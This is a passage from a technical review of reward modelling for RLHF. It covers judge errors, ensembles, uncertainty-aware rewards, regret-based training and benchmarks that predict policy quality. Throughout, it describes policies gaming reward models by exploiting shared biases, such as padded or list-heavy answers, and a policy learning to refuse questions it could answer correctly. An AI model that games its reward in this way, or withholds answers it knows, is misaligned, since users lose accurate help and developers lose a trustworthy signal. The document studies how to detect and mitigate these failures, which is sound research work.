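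The policy could still produce most of the answers it withheld. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it correctly answered 95% of the questions it had refused. Changing a few training verdicts was enough to cause many of the refusals. The 750 training questions included only 12 about former capitals that the policy answered correctly. In a copy of one judge's verdicts, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12. When none of the 12 answers was rejected, the Llama policy refused 31% of the test questions about former capitals. It refused 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all 12 were.

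A vote among judges didn't solve the problem. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers. The two policies trained on this vote refused to answer questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

The judges' individual mistakes had much less effect on new questions. During training, each judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges would have, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Yue and Vance also built a grader that rewarded an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. The policy learned which wrong answers earned a reward on the training questions, but did no better than chance at finding them on new ones.

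Fixed errors therefore spread to new prompts only if they follow a pattern that the policy can recognise. The policy learns little about other questions from a judge that wrongly rejects one capital, but it can learn a rule if the judge rejects most capitals of former states. In this experiment, the errors that a vote could have removed were mostly isolated ones, and the judges shared the errors that followed a pattern.

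Better-informed graders avoided the problem. Policies trained with the correct answers, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, refused at most 2% of the former capitals they had known. The judges also differed more at a more lenient threshold, where each accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Two of them still caused the Llama policy to refuse about 40% of those capitals, while the other two led to refusals of 3% and 7%. How much judges share an error can therefore depend on the threshold as well as on which models developers choose.

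## Policy training that takes reward uncertainty into account

If developers train a policy on the average of several reward models' scores, a response that every model scores 4 gets the same reward as one that half of them score 8 and the other half 0. Several methods instead give less weight to a high score when reward models disagree about it, or when a single model estimates that its own score is unreliable. These methods can still give a bad response a high reward if its scores are too high and the estimated uncertainty is low, and they can give a good response too little reward just because it is unusual.

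### Two penalties for disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of $k$ reward models. Worst-case reward is the lowest score, and variance-penalised reward is the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance:

$$r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

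Suppose three reward models score response A at 3, 3 and 3, and response B at 6, 5 and 0. The means are 3 and 3.67, so averaging favours B. The lowest scores are 3 and 0, so worst-case reward favours A. A third method subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean. A's variance is 0, so its reward stays at 3. B's variance is 6.9, so its reward falls to 2.98 when λ is 0.1 and to 0.22 when λ is 0.5. Any λ above 0.097 puts A ahead. Doubling all the scores would quadruple the variance and halve that threshold, so developers have to choose λ to suit the scale of the scores.

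With β and λ both at 0.1, the penalised rewards of A and B are so close that they raise the ideal policy's odds of choosing A over B by only 25%. GRPO doesn't keep the preference this weak, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group containing only A and B, A gets an advantage of +1 when λ is 0.1 and −1 when λ is 0.09.

The penalty protects the policy if the third model has detected a real fault in B, but it suppresses the better response if B is simply unlike anything in that model's training data. Neither formula helps with a bad response C that all three models score 7 because they overrate lists. The penalty even makes C more attractive relative to B, because it lowers B's reward but not C's. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper on pessimistic best-of-n sampling, rules out cases like C in its theoretical analysis by assuming that the reward model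 errs only on features outside its training data.

### The early results with synthetic rewards

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the reward models in the main experiments 44 million. Each ensemble had five reward models that started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data with different random seeds. In half of the experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, to imitate the rate at which human raters disagree.

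In best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it (70% in the abstract), compared with the average result for single reward models. These percentages depend on where the reward score's zero lies, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size. Averaging led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but neither cautious formula did.

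In PPO, the cautious formulas reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation required a KL penalty of 0.2, and the policy improved much less. The reward models' scores also show how the policy exploited disagreement between them. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on their average, but only about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty.

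Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons and also found that ensembles beat single models, but their policies still exploited errors that all the ensemble members shared. Several features of the synthetic design probably made such errors less visible. The gold model is right by definition, so if it overrates lists as the smaller models do, a policy that writes more lists appears to improve. The labels were flipped at random, which doesn't reproduce a bias that human raters share. The responses in the preference data came from the fine-tuned model that policy training started from, so they covered the policy's early responses better than responses from other models would.

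### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ensembles also need more computation, because every reward model has to score every response. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports a test in which an ensemble of four took 1,544 milliseconds to score a batch that a single model scored in 382. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a design that needs less computation. It puts several output layers on one network and uses the lowest of their scores to moderate the reward during PPO.

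*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights, the numbers inside the networks, to make a single reward model. If a score were a weighted sum of fixed features, averaging the weights would give exactly the average of the scores, but in a network with several layers it may not. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. It returns the input unchanged both when $a = b = 1$ and when $a = b = -1$. Averaging the weights of these two models gives $a = b = 0$, so the averaged model returns zero for every input.

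Weight averaging avoids this when the models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, because their weights are then "linearly mode connected", meaning that networks on the straight line between two of the models also perform well. Weight averaging therefore can't combine reward models from separate pretraining runs, which made better ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments than models from the same run.

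Ramé and colleagues report that, on a summarisation task, a policy trained by reinforcement learning with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. But a weight-averaged model outputs only one score, so it cannot show that its members disagreed about B, and the method treats B no more cautiously than A. WARM can therefore avoid suppressing a good unusual response, but it does not protect against C. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a bias shared by all the reward models still grew during PPO training with WARM.

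Fu and Xue apply weight averaging inside one reward model. They make eight copies, called experts, of each layer they modify in a fine-tuned language model. One expert processes every token, and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training the model on human comparisons, they merge each set of experts into a single layer. The expert that processed every token has a weight of 75% in the merged layer, and the other seven share the remaining 25% in proportions learned from 1,000 comparisons. The merged model scores responses as fast as an ordinary reward model, although training takes about twice as long.

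Their PPO experiments used a reward model with 13 billion parameters as the gold standard. With the merged models, the gold score still fell after its peak, but it ended well above the score of the policy trained with an ordinary reward model. The gold model had learned from the same preference data, so it may have missed errors that it shared with the others. GPT-4.1 nano also compared responses from the policies:

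| Merged model compared with | Six active experts: won / lost | Four active experts: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of four reward models | 22.0% / 17.6% | 11.8% / 17.1% |
| Variance-penalised ensemble | 23.9% / 13.7% | 16.5% / 9.6% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 28.3% / 11.5% | 27.0% / 9.6% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Both merged models did best against the worst-case ensemble and worst against the plain mean, which suggests indirectly that the cautious formulas produced a worse policy than averaging did. However, all these reward models were weak. In a separate accuracy test on helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary reward model was right 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and the best merged model was right 57.6% of the time.

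### Estimating uncertainty with one reward model

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one reward model to predict a range of ratings for each response. It learns from ratings of single responses and outputs several quantiles, which are values that the rating should fall below with given probabilities. For the quantile at level τ, the loss on a rating $r$ and a prediction $q$ is

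$$\tau \max(0,\, r - q) + (1 - \tau)\max(0,\, q - r)$$

At τ = 0.9, predicting one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and predicting one point too high adds 0.1. The loss is therefore smallest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. The median serves as the response's score.

The predicted quantiles may be too close together or too far apart, so Pan and colleagues check them against ratings held back from training. Suppose 11 quantiles divide the range of ratings into ten intervals, each with a predicted probability of 10%. For each held-back response, a program starts with the narrowest interval, then tries the shortest run of two neighbouring intervals, then of three, and so on, and counts how many intervals it needs to include the actual rating. If runs of nine intervals cover 90% of the held-back ratings, the method uses the shortest run of nine as the range for each new response,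 and a wide range means the score is unreliable.

This procedure, a form of conformal prediction, guarantees 90% coverage on average if new responses come from the same distribution as the held-back ones. Policy training changes the distribution of responses, so the guarantee may fail when the policy begins to exploit the reward model. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The width of the range also reflects how much ratings vary among responses that the model represents similarly, which is different from how much data the model was trained on. The range can therefore be wide for a controversial answer even after thousands of ratings, and it can be narrow for an answer unlike any in the training data if the network extrapolates badly.

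The method converts each width into a noise variance $n_i$ and uses it to change GRPO's advantages. It subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores, which leaves an estimate $s^2$ of the real variance in quality (a tiny constant keeps it positive). The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n_i}\cdot\frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's score and μ the group's mean. The first fraction is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for an unreliable one. If every response in a group has the same noise, the advantages are GRPO's multiplied by $s$ over the standard deviation of the scores. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a quality standard deviation of 0.02, they shrink to a fifth of their usual size. That directly addresses GRPO's full-sized updates on near-ties.

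The formula that converts the width of a 90% range into a noise estimate seems to contain an error. If ratings are normally distributed, the range is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but the formula divides the width by 1.645. This doubles the estimated standard deviation, so the method is more cautious than its assumptions imply.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the method with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful response scores 8. A long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20, which raises the group's mean to 9. GRPO therefore gives the useful response an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one an advantage of +1.66. According to the paper, the new formula brings the padded response's advantage close to zero because its range is wide.

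However, the formula still uses the unweighted mean of 9, so the useful response remains below average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded response and 1 for each of the others, the padded response's advantage becomes +0.40 and the useful response's becomes −0.22. The policy moves towards the padded response much less than before, but moves away from the useful one slightly more.

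The researchers tested whether scores with narrow ranges are accurate. For each method, they took the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and calculated R², the share of the variation in ratings that the scores explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
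| Best competing method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

People rated the responses in HelpSteer, and a language model rated those in UltraFeedback. The method did best on all three datasets, though only narrowly on HelpSteer. These results only measure how well it predicts ratings. The abstract claims less reward hacking and better alignment, but the paper reports no policy training and leaves those tests to future work.

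The method would not stop training from reinforcing response C, since a confident error has a narrow range and keeps its full weight. It should penalize a good but unusual response like B less than worst-case reward does, because worst-case reward can turn B's advantage from positive to negative, while Pan and colleagues' formula only brings it closer to zero.

### Worst reward or worst regret

Another approach starts from one reward model and considers every set of scores within some distance of the model's own. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the policy whose average reward is highest under the least favourable of these scores. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too cautious and propose minimising the worst regret instead. Regret is the difference between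 the reward of the best policy under a given set of scores and the reward of the chosen policy. For one prompt, with policy probabilities $\pi_i$ and possible true scores $s_i$, the two goals are

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{s}\,\sum_i \pi_i s_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\pi}\,\max_{s}\,\Big[\max_i s_i - \sum_i \pi_i s_i\Big]$$

The true scores may differ from the reward model's by at most δ in total. Suppose the reward model scores response A at 3 and response B at 2, and δ is 2. A policy that always writes A could score as low as 1, if A's true score is 1. A policy that writes each response half the time averages at least 1.5, because lowering either response's score by 2 reduces its average score by only 1. No policy has a higher worst-case average, so training for the worst case makes A and B equally likely, even though the reward model scores A higher.

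The even split has high regret. If A's true score is 5, always writing A would earn 5 and the even split earns 3.5, a regret of 1.5. Writing A 75% of the time lowers the worst-case regret to 0.75, the minimum possible. The regret method therefore gives a mixed policy that still favours A.

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret method never does worse than the worst-case method if the reward model ranks all responses correctly. In that case, though, always writing the top-ranked response is best and no caution is needed. The theorem supports the claim that worst-case training can be too cautious, but it doesn't show that the regret method is safer when the ranking is wrong.

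In practice, the regret method adds a bonus to the GRPO rewards of responses that score highly but that the policy rarely writes. The bonus uses a larger δ as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Wang and colleagues trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and evaluated it with a separate reward model. The table gives each method's highest improvement on the separate model, averaged over five runs, and its improvement on the training reward at the same point.

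| Method | Separate reward model, peak | Training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret method | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Variance-penalised ensemble | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Mean of an ensemble | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case method | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The worst-case method's low peak is consistent with the criticism that it is too cautious. Caution doesn't explain the result for ensembles, because plain averaging contains no penalty and still did worse than PPO with one reward model. These figures also seem to conflict with those of Coste and colleagues, who found that cautious ensembles matched or beat single models. Part of the reason may be that Coste and colleagues reported the gold score at the end of training, while Wang and colleagues reported its peak, which doesn't show whether a method prevents a later decline.

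A simpler version of the regret method, which gives the whole bonus to one response in each group, peaked at 1.17, below GRPO. The method's advantage therefore depends on how researchers implement the bonus. Wang and colleagues also used the separate reward model to set the initial δ and tune other settings, so its scores were not an independent test of the method, and no human raters compared the responses.

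The regret method would not catch response C either. Its δ limits only the total error for a prompt, not the error in each score, so a confidently overrated response keeps the highest probability under the policy. The bonus can help a good response that the policy rarely produces, but only if the reward model already scores it highly.

### Good responses that look bad

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show that protecting a policy from overrated responses can leave it exposed to underrated ones. They study DPO and related methods and construct two cases, each with three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1.

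In one case, the data contain many comparisons involving the best response and only one involving a poor response, which wins by chance. DPO and several of the other methods learn from this win and have at least about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 in average reward. In the other case, the policy already favours the best response, but that response loses its only comparison by chance, so training makes the policy worse. The KL penalty doesn't prevent either failure.

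Their method, POWER, trains the policy against a pessimistic reward function that still has to fit the comparisons. It finds the best policy in the first case but loses more than 0.2 in the second. Pessimism discounts rewards that the data support poorly, and in the second case the poorly supported reward is that of the best response.

For the second case, Rashidinejad and Tian change the labels during training. When the data contain few comparisons of two responses, the label moves quickly towards the policy's current preference, so the update shrinks to almost nothing and the policy keeps its initial preference between them. When there are many comparisons, the policy learns from them as usual.

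Adding these labels to POWER raised its judge-graded win rate on Arena-Hard by 1.3 to 3.5 points in four experiments with Llama-3-8B. The largest gain was from 38.0% to 41.5%, compared with 38.4% for DPO. Keeping the initial preference helps only if the initial policy was right. If it favoured a bad response that the data rarely cover, the changing labels would preserve that mistake.

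## Do tests of a reward model predict the policy it produces?

Developers usually choose a reward model before they train a policy on it, because scoring a fixed set of test items takes far less compute than a training run. Most choose by accuracy. Shen and colleagues' two StackExchange reward models were almost equally accurate, but raters preferred the policy trained on the more consistent one. A consistency test might therefore predict the policy's quality better than an accuracy test does. Checking this requires training a policy on each of many reward models and measuring how much each policy lost because its reward was imperfect.

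### Policy regret

Policy regret is the gap between the policy that training produced and the one that an ideal reward would have produced. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it as

$$\text{regret} = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average true reward, and $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest averages that any policy could reach within the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Nobody can find these extremes for a real language model. Wen and colleagues therefore train a second policy, $\pi^*$, directly on the true reward with the same settings, and calculate what share of its gain the first policy achieved:

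$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

If the reference policy scores 1, the second policy 3 and the first 2.5, the first has kept 75% of the possible gain.

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairings. Accuracy here is the share of RewardBench comparisons that the two models in a pairing ranked the same way.

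More accurate reward models tended to produce better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of the gain kept was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280, and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. The PPO figure is rather uncertain, since the correlation without a penalty was only 0.48 when Wen and colleagues compared different KL penalties using the same reward models. In that comparison, the correlation was 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1.

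### Why equal accuracy can give different policies

If errors were independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier calculation about Gao and colleagues' curves, accuracy $a$ alone would determine how much of an apparent improvement is real. Wen and colleagues calculate this share numerically, but it also has a simple formula, $\cos^2(\pi a)$, with $\pi \approx 3.14$. About 10% of the improvement would be real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%.

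The best-of-n results included clear exceptions. When the model trained on unflipped labels was used as the true reward, its score hardly fell as optimisation increased, whichever imperfect model selected the responses. But selecting with nearly any other model, including some of similar accuracy, eventually lowered the score when the true reward was a model trained with 15% of labels flipped. Independent noise can't cause such a fall.

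The pairings also show that agreement between two reward models doesn't determine regret, since swapping which model served as the true reward changed the regret but not the agreement. The invented example with responses A, B and C shows how this can happen. Its two reward models rank 96% of pairs the same way. At β = 0.25, a policy trained on model 1 keeps 19% of the possible gain if model 2 is the true reward. A policy trained on model 2 gets worse if model 1 is the true reward, losing about three times as much as it could have gained. The results differ because only model 2 gives a very high score to a response that the other model scores low.

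Some accuracy tests predicted the results better than others. For PPO, the most predictive tests compared a response near the top of the true ranking with one from the middle. For best-of-n, they compared a middling response with a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that the ranking of very good responses matters more for PPO because it moves the policy further. Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

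Rewording the test prompts made accuracy a worse predictor of PPO results, and the correlation kept falling as the researchers reworded more prompts. Rewording made less difference for best-of-n. Policy training used the original prompts, so the reworded test matched training less closely. The experiment shows that adding paraphrases to a test does not necessarily make it more predictive, but it didn't measure robustness itself.

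Randomly flipped labels are also a simple kind of error. When Wen and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data, the reward models' accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well, possibly because it differed so little between models.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how far apart a reward model's scores are, which accuracy does not measure. Reward variance is the variance of the model's scores over the responses the current policy writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such responses, so it is high only if the model gives clearly different scores to responses the policy is likely to write.

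With two possible responses, the effect on training is easy to calculate. Let the policy write the better response A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, and let θ be the log-odds of A. Without a KL penalty, the gradient of the average reward $J$ and the reward variance are

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r) = p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B)^2$$

Suppose the policy writes A half the time ($p = 0.5$). If one reward model scores A 1 point above B, the gradient is 0.25. If another scores A only 0.01 points above B, the gradient is 0.0025, and the policy takes 100 times as long to make the same progress, even though both reward models rank the responses perfectly. The gradient is also tiny if the gap is 1 point but the policy writes A only once in a thousand attempts.

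Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to any measure of reward, including true quality, because low variance keeps the policy's parameters from changing much.

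Longer training doesn't always make up for small gaps in reward, because with a KL penalty they change even the ideal policy only slightly. GRPO enlarges small gaps, along with noise, but it can't help much when the policy rarely produces A. If one response in a thousand is A, a group of 64 responses contains A only 6% of the time, and in the remaining groups all the rewards are equal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues multiplied all rewards by a constant, which did not change the pattern of results.

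None of this applies to best-of-n, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### A less accurate reward model that worked better

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained policies from Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and to relabel comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. They trained five reward models on these labels, replacing between 0% and 100% of the response pairs with pairs written by the starting policy. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table gives each model's properties after they put all the scores on the same scale.

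| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

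The policies were trained with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. Training on the reward model that ranked responses perfectly but left small gaps between their rewards raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly.

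After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, while accuracy on UltraFeedback responses had a correlation of −0.51. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because it comes from only six of them, one of which the researchers had deliberately made perfectly accurate but slow to improve the policy. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

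The advantage of high variance was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models than under ArmoRM, and could even fall. Policies trained with more accurate models typically reached a given true reward while diverging less from the starting policy. The best reward model for a short training run might therefore differ from the best one for a long run.

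Which reward model is best also depends on the policy being trained. Suppose one reward model gives a high score to an excellent response A and the same low score to everything else, and a second does this for an equally good response B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The opposite is true for a policy that writes B but not A.

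Razin and colleagues found the same dependence with four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. Which reward model raised the true reward most depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on RewardBench, had the highest variance for every policy and the largest increase in its own score, but it did not produce the largest increase in true reward.

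Remedies for inconsistency could also reduce reward variance. If Wu and colleagues' paraphrase regularisation brings all of a reward model's scores closer together, the policy will have less to learn from. Measuring reward variance before and after this training would show whether this happened.

### Benchmarks designed to predict training results

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the first reward model benchmark whose developers checked it against people's votes on trained policies. PPE combines 16,038 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' responses, with questions that have checkable answers. To test the benchmark, the researchers used nine leading reward models to choose training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained a policy on each set with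 DPO, and collected 12,190 votes on the policies through Chatbot Arena.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample. On most items in their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. They tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics, programming and factual questions, and used 17 of them to train policies with PPO. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, includes a similar best-of-n test, which measures quality by similarity to counsellors' responses.

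| Predictor | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Accuracy in Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| PPE | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-n | 0.87 |
| *PRMB* | 9 | Best-of-n | 0.70 |
| RewardBench 2, tested by *PRMB* | 9 | Best-of-n | 0.63 |

The figures for PPE and for RewardBench 2 with 113 models are Pearson correlations, and the rest are rank correlations. The number of models for *PRMB* is derived from its reported p-values. With nine models, swapping two in the ranking can close a gap like the one between 0.70 and 0.63, so *PRMB* has not clearly outperformed RewardBench 2. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, also claims a significantly higher correlation than other benchmarks, for both best-of-n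 and PPO.

PPE's 0.77 is similarly imprecise. With nine models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues had also compared many measures to find the best predictors, and the most successful was plain accuracy on the human comparisons. A reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

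Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. One reason may be that Frick and colleagues chose reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so their scores differed only slightly. Developers may also have tuned their models to the test. A high benchmark score did not guarantee a better policy. In the votes, four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though within the margin of error, and the lowest-scoring policy was trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

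RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results well but PPO results poorly. It identified the weakest reward models, but models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced similarly good policies when they suited the training setup. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which may hide differences in how much the policies overoptimised later.

Some reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. They came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the policy came from Tulu 3, a separate set of models developed from the same pretrained Llama. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the policy's. A smaller KL penalty didn't close the gap. One possible explanation is low reward variance under the Tulu policy, which researchers could measure. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks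 had the same problem with PPO. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the published reward model directly.

A benchmark could also be designed to forecast how much a policy will overoptimise. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, recommend using the degree of overoptimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks but not as the end goal.

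### Does consistency predict better than accuracy?

None of these studies shows that a consistency measure predicts policy quality better than accuracy does across many reward models. Shen and colleagues compared only two reward models. Zang and colleagues used ten, but didn't relate sensitivity to wording to the quality of normally trained policies.

The Ties section of RewardBench 2 is close to a consistency test. It uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Across the 113 reward models, Ties scores correlated less with best-of-n results than scores on most other sections did. Malik and colleagues note that none of the tasks they used to measure those results requires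 this skill, so it could still matter elsewhere.

The most favourable result comes from *R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of their verdicts predicted the quality of the trained policies only weakly, but an F-Score that also accounts for whether the reasons are sound correlated at 0.947 with policy quality on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. *R-Align* describes this as enforcing logical consistency, but the F-Score is closer to a stricter kind of accuracy, because a model could have sound reasons on every test item and still change its verdicts when someone rewords the responses.

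A convincing experiment would need reward models whose accuracy and consistency vary separately. Researchers could train about 50 reward models from several base models, using contrast-format data for some, paraphrases for others, and the same number of additional ordinary comparisons for the rest. They would then measure each model's accuracy, response consistency, robustness to rewording, agreement with the other models, and reward variance under each starting policy. Instruction consistency should add little to the forecast because each prompt's scores have a free constant, so including it would be a useful check.

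Next, they would train at least two starting policies on each reward model and have people compare the responses at several levels of KL divergence. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026) warns that judging a reward model by its policy mixes up the quality of the reward with the success of the training run. Each combination of reward model and starting policy would therefore need several random seeds and values of β.

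The researchers would mainly compare two forecasts of policy quality, one based on accuracy and reward variance and one that also used consistency. They would test both on reward models that they had not used to fit the forecasts. With 50 reward models, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between consistency and policy quality after controlling for accuracy and reward variance.

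With two starting policies, two values of β and three seeds, this would take 600 training runs. A first step that needs much less compute would be to run consistency tests on the 113 reward models that Malik and colleagues have already used for best-of-n, and check whether the results improve on accuracy as a predictor of best-of-n performance. Any improvement would still need to be confirmed with PPO, where RewardBench 2 scores predicted performance much less well.
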